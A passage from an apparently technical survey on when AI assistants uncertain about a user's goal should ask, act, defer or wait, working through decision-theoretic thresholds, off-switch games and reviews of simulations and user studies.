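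Over many decisions, the assistant may have to keep asking. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models an agent that meets a new situation in each round and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding irreparable harm, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these chances. This is much stricter than maximizing their average, because an agent that is 99.9 percent safe in every round has only about a 37 percent chance of getting through a thousand rounds without irreparable harm.

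Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always have avoided one. This holds even though they assume that the mentor's action in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. But the result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough that an agent could learn it if mistakes were harmless. Then, as the number of rounds grows, both the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor's and the share of rounds in which it asks approach zero.

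The agent in this model never observes a payoff, so its behavior can't depend on the payoff function. The guarantee therefore covers every payoff function with the similarity property at once, which helps an assistant that doesn't know which candidate reward is true. But it ensures only that the agent does nearly as well as the mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to MDPs in which actions can have permanent effects. In these MDPs, the regret and the number of questions may both keep growing, but more slowly than the number of steps.

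### When the answer is worth more than the question

A question can be valued by how much its answer improves the later decision. This idea is old, and *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) places it in a long line of research on interactive systems. In the train example at h = 20 with no pass, a correct answer is worth 10 at even odds, so the assistant should ask if c is below 10. At p = 0.9, the York ticket is already worth 7 on average, so a correct answer adds only 3 and the assistant should ask only if c is below 3.

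A good compromise makes the question less valuable. If a pass saves 6, asking at even odds is worthwhile only when c is below 4. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) models the same trade-off. In one of its examples, a customer asks a bartender what drinks there are. The bartender can list only the cocktails, only the soft drinks, or everything, and can also ask what the customer is after. The right short list is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and the full list 1 − δ because it takes longer. If ε is the probability that the customer wants the less likely kind, the best reply without a question falls short of 1, on average, by the smaller of ε and δ. Asking therefore makes sense only when the bartender is unsure and the full list is long.

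The amount of uncertainty alone is a poor guide to whether to ask. At p = 0.9, the assistant is equally unsure at h = 4 and at h = 20, but a correct answer is worth 1.4 in the first case and 3 in the second. At h = 20, the answer is worth 10 at both p = 0.5 and p = 0.65, although the assistant is less unsure at p = 0.65. Some systems still use uncertainty to decide whether to ask. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) asks whenever the entropy of its beliefs about the goal exceeds a scaled interruption cost. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) recommends stopping when a question's cost exceeds its value, but measures that value as information gained, so someone has to decide how much of the user's time a bit of information justifies.

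In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) argue that a question can score highly on information gain without helping with the task. Their assistant, a language model, simulates the user's possible answers and estimates the reward it could earn after each. It asks only if the average of these rewards, minus any penalties for asking, is higher than the reward it expects from acting immediately.

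An answer is worth less if the user sometimes gets it wrong. At h = 20 and even odds, a 90-percent-accurate answer leaves the assistant 90 percent sure, so the ticket she names is worth 7, and so is the answer, compared with 10 for a perfect one. If she is right with probability r, the ticket is worth 30r − 20, which is positive only if r exceeds 2/3. At or below that accuracy, her answer is worth nothing, because the assistant would buy nothing whatever she said. A wrong ticket does less harm at h = 4, where even a 60-percent-accurate answer is worth 1.4.

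The value of asking also depends on the prior. When h = 20 and the assistant gives York a probability of 0.9, a 90-percent-accurate answer of "Bath" only brings the odds to even, so the assistant buys nothing. Asking is worth 0.9 in this case, compared with 3 if answers were always correct.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also allow for corrections after the assistant acts. Suppose the refund fee is £4, the assistant may now buy a second ticket, and the user will see a message before the offer ends. The assistant can buy the York ticket, tell her, and exchange it if she objects. This saves her 10 if she keeps the ticket and 6 if she exchanges it, an average of 8 at even odds. Asking first is better only if c is below 2 plus half the trouble of sending a correction.

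Their method values each question as if the assistant will act right after the answer, a limitation they acknowledge. Suppose each advance ticket is valid on a single train, and the user may want the morning or the evening train to either city, with all four combinations equally likely. At h = 20, learning only the city or only the time leaves a 50 percent chance of picking the right train, which isn't enough to justify buying a ticket. Each question is therefore worth nothing on its own, even though asking both is worth 10.

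### Horvitz's thresholds for doing nothing, asking and acting

The threshold p* from Horvitz separates acting from doing nothing. Adding dialogue as a third option gives two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, and one between asking and acting.

Let b be the gain from an action the user wants, l the loss from one she doesn't want, and c the loss from asking a question, all compared with doing nothing. If she wants the action with probability p, acting is worth pb − (1 − p)l and asking is worth pb − c. Asking beats doing nothing when p is above c/b, and acting beats asking when p is above 1 − c/l. With b = 10, l = 20 and c = 2, the program should do nothing when p is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.9, and act when it is above 0.9. The middle range shrinks as c grows and disappears at c = bl/(b + l), about 6.7 here, where both thresholds equal p* = 2/3.

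The thresholds also depend on the circumstances. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting should be higher. A user in a hurry loses more when the program does nothing, which lowers the threshold. LookOut let users set both thresholds.

In the train example at h = 20, doing nothing is never the best choice when c is below 10, because the user certainly wants one of the tickets. The assistant should ask when p is between c/30 and 1 − c/30, and otherwise buy the ticket the user more likely wants.

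### Asking now or one step later

Suppose the assistant will need the answer sooner or later, the question costs c whenever it asks, and a reward one step later counts g times as much as a reward now. If the assistant asks before its first action and gets a correct answer at once, its expected value is

Σ p(R) V(R) − c.

If it takes action a first and asks just before its second action, its expected value is

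Σ p(R) Q(R, a) − gc.

Subtracting the second from the first, with the best available a, shows that asking first is better exactly when

minₐ Σ p(R) L(R, a) > (1 − g)c.

The left-hand side is the smallest expected first-step loss, which is also the value of perfect information before the first action. The right-hand side is how much the assistant reduces the penalty for asking by waiting one step.

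If the candidates share an optimal first action, the left-hand side is zero, so the assistant should act first and ask later, as the robot does with the pie dough. In a first-step conflict, the left-hand side is positive and the right-hand side is often very small. With g = 0.99 and a penalty of 10 for asking, the assistant should ask first if the expected loss exceeds 0.1.

For the seedlings, at even odds and g = 0.9, the expected first-step loss is 2.7 for watering and 18 for not watering, so asking today is better than asking tomorrow when c is below 27. Asking today is worth 17 − c, and letting the seedlings die without asking is worth −1, so asking is worthwhile only if c is below 18. Since 18 is less than 27, the assistant should ask today whenever asking is worthwhile.

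The conclusion can reverse if the assistant might learn the reward after its first action without having to ask. If this happens with probability q, the assistant has to ask later only with probability 1 − q, and the right-hand side becomes (1 − g(1 − q))c. With g = 0.99, c = 10 and q = 1/2, the expected loss has to exceed 5.05 instead of 0.1.

Waiting is also favored when the cost of asking will fall. If the later cost is c′, the right-hand side becomes c − gc′. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* uses an interruption cost that is high just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum, so a second question is worth delaying. The cost can also rise with delay. *EgoAsk* (2026), a study of household robots that learn about their owners' belongings, points out that a question may still be useful after the convenient moment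 to answer it has passed. If c′ is greater than c/g, the assistant should ask first even when the candidates share an optimal first action.

The assistant also doesn't need to ask first if doing nothing for one step has no first-step loss under any candidate reward. Doing nothing is then optimal under every candidate, so there is no conflict yet. In the train example, waiting is harmless until shortly before the offer ends, so the assistant can delay its question until then, provided it leaves enough time for a reply. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) remarks that theories of clarification generally predict that timing matters but don't measure how much.

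### Proposing an action and letting the user veto it

An assistant can also ask by proposing an action and waiting, which is the deferral option that Benavoli and colleagues analyze. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues had already proved in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that a robot loses nothing by letting a rational human switch it off before it acts. If the proposed action has utility U for the human, deferring is worth the average of max(U, 0) over the robot's beliefs about U. This is strictly better than either acting or doing nothing if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative.

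Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken the result to the theorem that free information never has negative value, because the human's decision reveals whether U is positive. But a veto reveals less than an answer can. At even odds, proposing the York ticket is worth 5 whatever h is, while asking the user which client she meant is worth 10 before any deduction for asking. If she needs the Bath ticket, the assistant can buy it after her answer, but after she vetoes the York ticket she has no ticket unless the assistant makes another proposal.

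The argument assumes that her decision depends on U. If she pressed the switch at random, deferring could never beat the better of the other two options. If she wrongly approves or rejects the York ticket with probability e, at h = 20 and even odds, deferring is worth 5 − 15e, which is positive only when e is below 1/3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler doesn't.

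The user may also lack information that the assistant has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that writes code to delete some files. The code works properly on only one version of the user's operating system, which is equally likely to be 1.0 or 2.0. Only the assistant knows which version the code works on, and only the user knows which version she has.

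| User's system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the user should approve only if she has version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If it runs code for version 1.0 immediately and asks only about code for version 2.0, the average rises to 1.75. So an assistant with a perfectly rational user should sometimes act without asking, even though asking carries no penalty in this model. If the assistant could tell her which code it had written, the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant loses nothing by leaving the decision to a rational user if it can tell her everything it has observed. In the train example, the assistant would say that the ticket is non-refundable when it asks whether to buy it.

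### Learning from the user's actions

Watching the user can replace asking her, but only if her actions distinguish between the candidate rewards. In the train example, her earlier trips suited both rewards, so seeing more trips like them wouldn't help.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies this problem with a human and a robot who build a shape from blocks. Two blocks already form a tower. The human adds one block, then the robot adds another. Under goal 1, both new blocks belong beside the tower. Under goal 2, one goes beside it and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong block loses 1.

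Placing a block beside the tower suits both goals. Suppose the robot assumes that the human chooses at random among the moves that are best for her goal, without considering what the robot will infer. A block beside the tower is then weak evidence for goal 1, because under goal 2 she would have put it on top half the time. If the robot's probability for goal 1 was b, it rises to 2b/(1 + b), and making her more rational can't raise it further. For b = 0.2 the new probability is 1/3, so the robot still considers goal 2 more likely and puts its own block on top. If she had put the first block on top, the robot would have been certain of goal 2. A human who wants the goal 1 shape therefore can't get it when b is below 1/3.

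The outcome is different if she chooses her move with the robot's reaction in mind and the robot knows this. Under goal 2, putting the block on top is safer for her, since the robot will then certainly reply correctly. A block beside the tower therefore clearly indicates goal 1, and a single move reveals the goal whatever the prior. She loses no value by signaling, because each signal is also part of a perfect plan for the goal it indicates. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that whenever every goal has its own signals and none of them sacrifices value, the pair does as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. Her first move then works like a question with c = 0.

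The robot may be wrong to assume that the human is signaling. Suppose she isn't, and under goal 2 she puts her block in each of the two places half the time. With a prior of b = 0.2, a robot that treats every move as a signal then averages 1.2 points, while a robot that takes moves at face value averages 1.6. The first robot always gets 2 points with a human who does signal. At this prior, treating moves as signals gives a higher average score only if more than half of users signal.

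Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend the approach by arguing that it gives people more control over the robot even when its model of them is inaccurate. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a less encouraging result for a task where the human doesn't know at first which option is best. Actions that serve purely as a code can lead to optimal learning, but performance can be arbitrarily bad if the robot decodes them differently. In the repeated game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, agreeing on a code beforehand improves the guarantee, so that assistance regret over T rounds grows at most roughly as T^(1/2) instead of T^(3/4). For 10,000 rounds, these are 100 and 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

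### When the user is away, mistaken or undecided

Before asking an absent user a question, the assistant should allow for the chance that it will go unanswered. LookOut waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want its help, then apologized and disappeared. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) separates the cost κ of notifying someone from the cost η of answering, and adds a delay cost for every period the task remains unfinished. At h = 20 and even odds, if the user answers with probability q and there is no delay cost, asking is worthwhile when κ + qη is below 10q. With κ = 1 and η = 3, asking breaks even at q = 1/7.

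A lack of reply is harder to handle under an approval rule, because the assistant is not allowed to act on its best guess. If the task is to keep seedlings alive, waiting for permission could kill them. Such a rule needs an instruction for when nobody answers.

A second person's answer can make up for the unreliability of the first. At h = 20 and even odds, a single answer with 60 percent accuracy is worth nothing. If two people each answer with that accuracy and err independently, they agree 52 percent of the time, and when they agree they are right about 69 percent of the time. That is barely enough to justify a purchase, and it makes the pair of answers worth 0.4. Asking the same user twice is unlikely to achieve this, because whatever misled her the first time will probably mislead her again.

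A user who hasn't decided may say York just to end the call. An assistant that takes this as her true reward will buy a ticket she can't return. It would do better to tell her that York has the larger order, that Bath has waited longer and that the ticket is non-refundable, which might help her decide. It should also accept "I don't know yet" as an answer. The algorithms of Zhang and colleagues don't allow that reply, since they require every feature to turn out to be free or locked. In the train example, that reply is a reason to buy the pass if there is one, and otherwise to remind her shortly before the offer ends.

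## Simulated agents with conflicting candidate rewards

In the train example, the candidate rewards are given, but a learning agent has to get its candidates from data, and they may all be wrong in the same way. Simulations show how well the four responses work with candidates learned from data. A simulation can also make a response look better than it is if the designer has put a harmless option into the task.

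### A help action that always pays the same

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits. For each picture, the agent chooses a label from 0 to 9 or a "help" action. The right label gives a reward of 1, a wrong label gives 0, and "help" always gives 0.25. After training, the agents received 10,000 pictures of clothing and 20,800 of letters instead of digits.

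The candidate rewards are 2,000 neural networks. Each learned to predict the reward of every action from the digit pictures, but with different starting values and a different order of examples. No training picture shows a boot, so the networks' predictions for boots can differ. One may predict a reward for label 3, and another for label 8. Their predictions for the help action match because its reward never changed during training.

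The agents choose by k-of-N optimization, a method Chen and Bowling published in 2012. The algorithm draws N candidate rewards at random, computes the current policy's value under each, and keeps the k rewards that give the lowest values. It then adjusts the policy to raise its average value under those k rewards. In this study, the algorithm repeats these steps 100 times, with a fresh draw each time. If k equals N, the agent maximizes expected value. With k = 1 and a large N, it comes close to maximin.

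In the train ticket example with h = 4 and no pass, if York has probability 0.9, the York ticket is worth 8.6 on average. Under 1-of-2, the York reward sets the ticket's score only if both draws are York, which happens 81 percent of the time. The ticket scores 7.34, so the assistant still buys it. Under 1-of-20, all twenty draws are York only 12 percent of the time. The ticket's score drops to about −2.3, so the assistant tosses the fair coin instead, which scores 3 under both rewards.

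The most cautious agent in the study, 1-of-20, chose help for 89 percent of clothing images and 68 percent of letters when it treated each image as a separate problem. A greedy agent, which relies on a single network, chose help for less than 2 percent of clothing images. When the cautious agent did label a letter, it was usually one that looks like a digit, such as o, s or z. It chose help for only 2 percent of real digits.

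The rates were much lower, at 29 percent for clothing and 6 percent for letters, when a single policy had to cover all the images. When each image is a separate problem, each gets its own worst-case network. With a single policy, one network has to be the worst case for thousands of images together. A network that makes labeling boots look bad may make labeling shirts look fine, so much of the risk averages out.

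The 89 percent figure is more relevant if everything depends on one strange image. If the agent will sort thousands of images for a user with one reward function, the 29 percent figure is more informative, because assuming a new worst case for every image gives the imaginary adversary the excessive power that Regan and Boutilier objected to.

"Help" is also a misleading name for the eleventh action, because nobody answers and the agent never learns the right label. The action is a fallback, like the rail pass. A real question with a correct answer would be worth 1 − c, where c is the reward lost by asking, so it would beat this fallback whenever c is less than 0.75. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent finds a safe fallback, and doesn't test queries. It also defines no reward for clothing or letters, so the help rates describe behavior and can't be converted into regret.

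### Does the agent need risk aversion?

An agent with no idea which label fits a boot should give each label a one-in-ten chance of being rewarded. A guess then has an expected reward of 0.1 and help has 0.25, so an ordinary expected-value maximizer would choose help. It would do so whenever no label had more than a one-in-four chance.

The greedy agent's problem is overconfidence. It passed over help on 98 percent of the clothing images, so its network must have predicted more than 0.25 for some label on each of those. Averaging the networks didn't fully fix this. The 10-of-10 agent, which maximizes the average prediction, chose help less often than the 1-of-20 agent. With one policy for all the clothing, that means less than 29 percent of the time, so the average prediction for some label must still have been above 0.25 on most images.

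Risk aversion compensated for these predictions. Better-calibrated networks might have produced the same behavior without it, but the study doesn't make that comparison.

Risk aversion also fails if the networks haven't learned which action is safe. Mohammedalamen and colleagues repeated the task with noise in the rewards and only 1 percent of the training pictures, about 600. Networks with settings meant to make them more cautious then chose help no more often on unfamiliar images, because they hadn't yet learned that help gives a small, steady reward. With 10 percent of the pictures, the effect of risk aversion returned and was even stronger than with the full set.

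### Ten risky labels and no help

The second task removes the help action and makes both gains and losses larger for higher labels. Choosing label a earns a + 1 if it is right and loses (a + 2)/9 if it is wrong. Label 0 therefore earns 1 or loses about 0.22, while label 9 earns 10 or loses about 1.22. The agent has to work out that low labels are the cautious choice. On clothing images, the 1-of-20 and 1-of-10 agents picked systematically lower labels than the agents that weren't risk-averse.

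In this task, honest uncertainty is not enough. If each label has a one-in-ten chance of being right, label a is worth

(a + 1)/10 − (9/10)(a + 2)/9 = −1/10,

whatever a is. An expected-value maximizer has no reason to prefer label 0 to label 9.

A maximin agent has a reason to favor low labels. Its best single choice is label 0, which loses 0.22 at worst, but it can do better by randomizing. If it picks label a with probability proportional to 1/(10a + 11), its average payoff is −0.1 whichever label is right. This mixture picks label 0 about 33 percent of the time and label 9 about 4 percent. Its average label is about 2.5, compared with 4.5 for a uniform guess. The cautious agents' lower average labels could therefore come either from always picking label 0 or from a random choice that favors small stakes.

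A third task includes the help action again, but help is available only when a signal in the input is on. The action then gives a reward of 0.05. When the signal is off, it gives -11/9, the same as the worst wrong label. The risk-averse agents used the help action for clothing when the signal was on. When it was off, they never used the action and picked low labels instead.

In this task, caution also reduced the share of familiar pictures labeled correctly. With help available and each digit treated as a separate problem, the 1-of-20 agent labeled 84 percent of the digits correctly and chose help for another 10 percent, while the 10-of-10 agent labeled 99 percent correctly.

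### A car that slows down

The last task in the study is a small driving game. The car earns 1 for each space it moves forward, loses 2 for each space of ditch, and loses twice its speed when it drives over an obstacle. Obstacles appear only in the ditches during training, but they also appear on the road in the test.

Some of the candidate reward networks treat an obstacle on the road like one in the ditch, while others, trained only on high rewards for the road, predict no harm. Full speed is best if the obstacle is harmless. The more risk-averse agents drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles, and hit them at lower speeds. The others almost always drove at full speed.

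Driving slowly is a compromise here, since it loses some distance if obstacles are harmless and limits the damage if they aren't. No one had marked it as safe in advance. But the result depends on some networks having generalized from the ditch to the road. If all 2,000 had learned that the road is always good, no setting of k and N would have slowed the car.

The method also assumes that the agent knows exactly how the world responds to its actions. The car knows how far it will travel after braking, but not the penalty for a collision. Mohammedalamen and colleagues introduce the problem with a driver meeting snow for the first time, who doesn't know the stopping distance either.

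### Lava on the test map

In the 2017 lava experiments in inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave two robots a map that was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, along with a reward function written for that map. They then tested the robots on a map that was 5 percent lava. One robot took the written reward literally, and the other used the maximin planner described earlier. The researchers counted how many runs touched lava.

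The experiment had four versions. In the first, the robot can recognize lava, but the written reward is not a reliable guide to lava's value. In the second, two sensors agree throughout training, but then one reads lava as grass and the other reads it as the target. The last two are harder because the robot has no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. In one, the designer fits a reward formula directly to these numbers, using examples of dirt, grass and target. In the other, the designer first trains a classifier to name the terrain from the numbers, then bases the reward on its output.

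The cautious robot touched lava less often than the literal one, and it reliably avoided lava in the two simple versions. The classifier version was much harder for both robots. A classifier trained only on dirt, grass and target has to label lava as one of the three, and if it labels lava as target, the literal robot heads for it. The cautious robot also does worse because it has to reason about its uncertainty after the classifier has discarded much of the information.

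The score counts only contact with lava. A robot that never left its starting square would score perfectly, as would one that refused to step on anything new. The unfamiliar terrain was always bad in these tests, so a robot could not lose points for avoiding something new and good. According to the paper, the test map usually offered a path similar to those in training, so the robot could usually avoid the conflict. The experiment doesn't show what it would do if every route crossed unfamiliar terrain.

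### Ten steps before the reward arrives

Turner and colleagues tested waiting in two small gridworlds. In one, an agent on its way to a goal can push a crate permanently into a corner. In the other, it can bump into a person pacing back and forth. They compared an agent trained only to reach the goal with one trained using attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalizes changes in what the agent could still achieve. The scoring assumes that each agent learns the true reward after ten steps and plays optimally from then on. Neither agent saw the rewards used for scoring.

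| Reward used for scoring | AUP's advantage, crate world | AUP's advantage, person world |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random rewards, mean | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 random rewards, median | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Reach the goal without the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The exact opposite of that reward | −2 | −20 |

With random rewards, the AUP agent did better on 78 percent of draws in the crate world but on only 49 percent in the person world. The authors don't know why the two worlds differ. The person-world result suggests that keeping options open is about as likely to hurt as to help for a typical reward, though the gains there were larger than the losses.

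In the last two rows, the AUP agent gains hundreds of points under one reward and loses only a few under its opposite. If both agents had to keep to fixed policies, the gain and the loss would be equal. Almost all of the AUP agent's advantage must therefore come from what it can still do after step ten. It can push the crate into the corner later if that turns out to be wanted, but the other agent can't get the crate out again.

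The size of the gain reflects the chosen penalty. A side effect costs 2 at every step, which adds up to 500 over an infinite horizon at the discount factor of 0.996. A milder penalty would have given a smaller gain. The paper also calls the large advantages unsurprising, since AUP was designed to pass these two tests.

The comparison tests whether an existing method scores well by the theory's standard. It doesn't test the theory's best waiting policy, which needs a prior over the candidate rewards. In both worlds, a careful agent could avoid the side effect and still reach the goal.

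### Early tests of asking

The simulations in which an assistant questions the user began with small problems and perfectly truthful users. Regan and Boutilier generated 20 random tasks, each with ten states and five actions, and therefore 50 unknown rewards. The assistant started with an upper and a lower bound for each reward. It could ask whether a reward was at least the midpoint of its bounds, so every answer halved the range.

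The study compared two ways of choosing the next question. One asks about the reward with the widest range. The other multiplies the range by how often the current policy, or the adversary's rival policy, would collect that reward. The study tested each method with two rules for choosing policies, minimax regret and maximin.

The best combination was minimax regret with the second way of choosing questions. It reduced the largest possible regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per unknown reward. The policy was already close to optimal after fewer than 50 questions, and the rest were mostly needed to prove that it was that good. The maximin policies had much higher regret under the true reward. Minimax regret also led to more useful questions, so after the first few it beat maximin even on worst-case value, which maximin is designed to maximize.

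At the end, the ranges still had 67.8 percent of their original total width. Always asking about the widest range cut this to 15.6 percent but reduced regret more slowly. The method that reduced regret faster had stopped learning about most of the rewards because they no longer affected the choice of policy. The remaining candidates shared an optimal policy, although the assistant was still far from knowing the user's reward.

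A second test, with 900 state-action pairs, involved dividing computing resources between two servers. Regret fell to almost zero after 200 questions. Questions covered 12 percent of the possible rewards under the minimax-regret method, and more than 68 percent under the maximin version with the same kind of question selection.

These results make asking questions look easy, partly because the simulated user never makes mistakes or gets tired. Two hundred numerical questions might be reasonable for a server that can calculate the answers, but they are far too many for someone who wants a train ticket.

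In 2018, Zhang and colleagues let a robot ask only one question, about up to k features. The robot crosses a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets and doesn't know which carpets it may dirty. It receives a penalty of up to 1 for crossing a square without a carpet, and none for crossing a carpet. In 1,500 trials, they rated each question from 0, for the question with the smallest worst-case regret, to 1, for a useless one.

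The algorithm found the best question in every case where it could be checked against an exhaustive search. A greedy algorithm did about as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets, but did worse by comparison as that number grew. Once the robot could ask about nearly every carpet, even a random question was good. Careful selection is most useful when there are many poor questions to choose from, and the largest gap came when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets, which gives 210 possible questions.

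That test always included a carpet-free path along the left and top edges, so the robot had a safe default before it asked anything. The 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues removed that path. The robot had to find a permitted route, or prove that none existed, on maps with 10 to 14 carpets and five walls. Both of their scoring methods for choosing the next question came close to the lowest possible average number of questions, and the one that takes more computation came slightly closer. Finding the optimal question took about 41 seconds each time with 14 carpets.

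They then varied how likely the user was to permit each carpet. A simpler rule that looks only for a safe route did well when most carpets were free, and one that tries to rule out every route did well when most were locked. The two main methods stayed close to optimal across the range. The same pattern held on a larger map with 40 carpets, although they could compare the methods there only with an oracle that was given the answers.

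### Recent simulations that vary the question

Newer work focuses more on the burden of asking a question and on whether the user can be trusted to answer it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* tests its method on two tasks, with language models playing the users. In the first, the user asks an ambiguous question and a second model grades the assistant's answer from 0 to 1. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared methods that value a clarifying question by its effect on the grade with methods that value it by the uncertainty it removes. With GPT-5.4-mini, when the assistant's first answer was final, the uncertainty-based methods came close on correctness but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

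They also used a smaller model to test different penalties, subtracted from the grade for each question or correction. When each method was tuned to the penalty, theirs did best at penalties above 0.008. That is very small, since a question needs to improve the grade by less than one point in a hundred to make up for it. With no penalty, another method did slightly better.

In another version, the simulated user could correct a wrong answer. The new method then needed fewer questions and corrections in total, because it often answered first and let the user object, while the other methods needed more. This matches the train case with a refundable ticket.

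The second task is cooking for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk.

| Method | Share of preferences met |
|---|---|
| Model trained to ask | 44% |
| New method, without examples | 49.5–51.5% |
| New method, with examples of other users | 56.0–58.8% |

Without examples, the new method roughly matched an assistant that always asked, with one-eleventh as many questions. With examples, it beat that assistant by about 6 percentage points. Much of that gain may come from the different way the new method tracks the user's likely preferences, so the result doesn't show that asking fewer questions improves the cooking.

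The simulated users are a weak point. People who checked the first task agreed with the simulated user's decision to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases, and with the grades in 41 of 57. That is good enough for comparing methods, but small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

Unreliable answers are the subject of a calculation in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). A robot asks whether the goal is A or B, asks for confirmation k − 1 times, and starts over if the answers disagree. Each answer is wrong with probability ε, and each question delays the result by one step, which multiplies its value by γ. The value of the procedure is

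γᵏp / (1 − γᵏq),

where p = (1 − ε)ᵏ is the chance that all k answers are right and q = 1 − p − εᵏ is the chance that they disagree.

At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, one answer gives a value of 0.891, two give 0.964 and three give 0.958, so the robot should check back once. If only one answer in a hundred is wrong, stopping after the first answer is slightly better. One answer is also best at ε = 0.1 if γ is lowered to 0.9, which penalizes delay more. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely when the same user answers every time.

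An agent with a limited number of questions also has to predict where an answer will help. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this in an artificial chain of 24 states, with a limit of 12 queries. The agent resolved 10.2 cases with a perfect predictor and 8.8 with one that generalized between similar states. With a predictor that learned about each state separately, it resolved 5.5, no more than with one that treated every state alike.

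*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses gridworlds in which every square has a random reward, and measures the remaining uncertainty about the rewards separately from the regret of the learned policy. Some of its 10 × 10 maps have only two possible starting squares, so a good method should learn to ignore the parts of the map that don't matter when starting from those squares.

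### Which response won, and what the designers had built in

| Simulation | What the candidates disagree about | Safe option in the task | What did well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammedalamen and colleagues, first task | Which label pays | Help, always worth 0.25 | The fallback |
| Mohammedalamen and colleagues, driving | Harm from obstacles on the road | None marked as safe | Slowing down |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | The value of lava | Usually a familiar route | Going around |
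| Turner and colleagues | Almost everything, or the sign of one reward | A harmless route to the goal | Keeping options open |
| Regan and Boutilier | The size of each reward | None | Selective questions |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2018 | Which carpets are off limits | A carpet-free route | One well-chosen question |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | Which carpets are off limits | None, but the robot may give up | Selective questions |
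| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues | What the user meant | Corrections, in one version | Selective questions, or acting first |

Which response won depended mostly on the options the designers provided. Caution won where the agent had a fallback or a detour, and asking won where users were available and truthful. No study let the same agent choose among a compromise, a coin toss, waiting and a question, so we can't rank the four responses from the table. The driving game is the best evidence for compromise because the agents had to discover it.

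The severity of the conflict is just as hard to compare. Regan and Boutilier track minimax regret as the answers come in, but most of the other studies report help rates, contact with lava or numbers of questions. For the first digit task, though, regret can be calculated from the payoffs. If all ten labels are possible, help has a regret of 0.75 whichever label is right, and a uniform guess has an expected regret of 0.9. If only two labels are possible, a coin toss between them has an expected regret of 0.5, which is lower than that of help. Help has lower regret than a uniform guess only when more than four labels are possible, so the clothing images, which might get any label, are close to the best case for help.

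Random choice has been tested the least. The k-of-N agents were free to randomize, but the experiments don't separate the benefit of randomizing from the benefit of choosing safer actions. A direct test based on the train example would vary how much the pass saves and how much a call costs, then check whether an assistant switches between the coin, the pass and the call at the thresholds worked out earlier. None of these simulations varies the quality of the compromise and the cost of asking together, so they can't show whether agents switch at the right points.

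## Studies of human users and tests of language models

Real people are busier than simulated users and less clear about what they want, so experiments with them can give rough estimates of quantities that the theory leaves open, such as how much a question inconveniences the user. Few of these experiments were designed to study first-step conflicts, but several contain one because the assistant has to act before it can tell which goal the person has.

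### Building a house from a plan the assistant can't see

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their Minecraft assistant with 16 people. Each participant built the same house five times from a plan that the assistant could not see. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the assistant, with a model trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human player. The order of these four rounds varied between participants.

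The assistant cannot ask questions, so it must either act or watch. A correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Leaving aside what the assistant might learn from the person's reaction, it should place a block only when it is more than 50 percent sure the block is correct. Its behavior roughly fits this threshold. It watches the person outline the foundation before digging it out, and it completes a roof after working out the structure from the person's actions. It still makes mistakes, and in one case it built the walls too tall. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

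An earlier version, which used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, was far too cautious. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

Participants placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the final assistant than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation model and 4.0 for the human expert. The way it learned from corrections impressed several participants.

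In this game, a single action removes a wrong block, and much of the early work, such as digging, suits many different houses. The study therefore supports starting with shared work and correcting mistakes later, but it provides little evidence about first steps that cannot be undone. The participants also had the plan in front of them, so none was undecided.

### Helping without guessing the goal

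*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes an assistant that tries to increase the person's empowerment instead of estimating their goal. Empowerment measures how many different future states the person could bring about. This approach resembles the waiting policies that keep options open, except that the options belong to the person.

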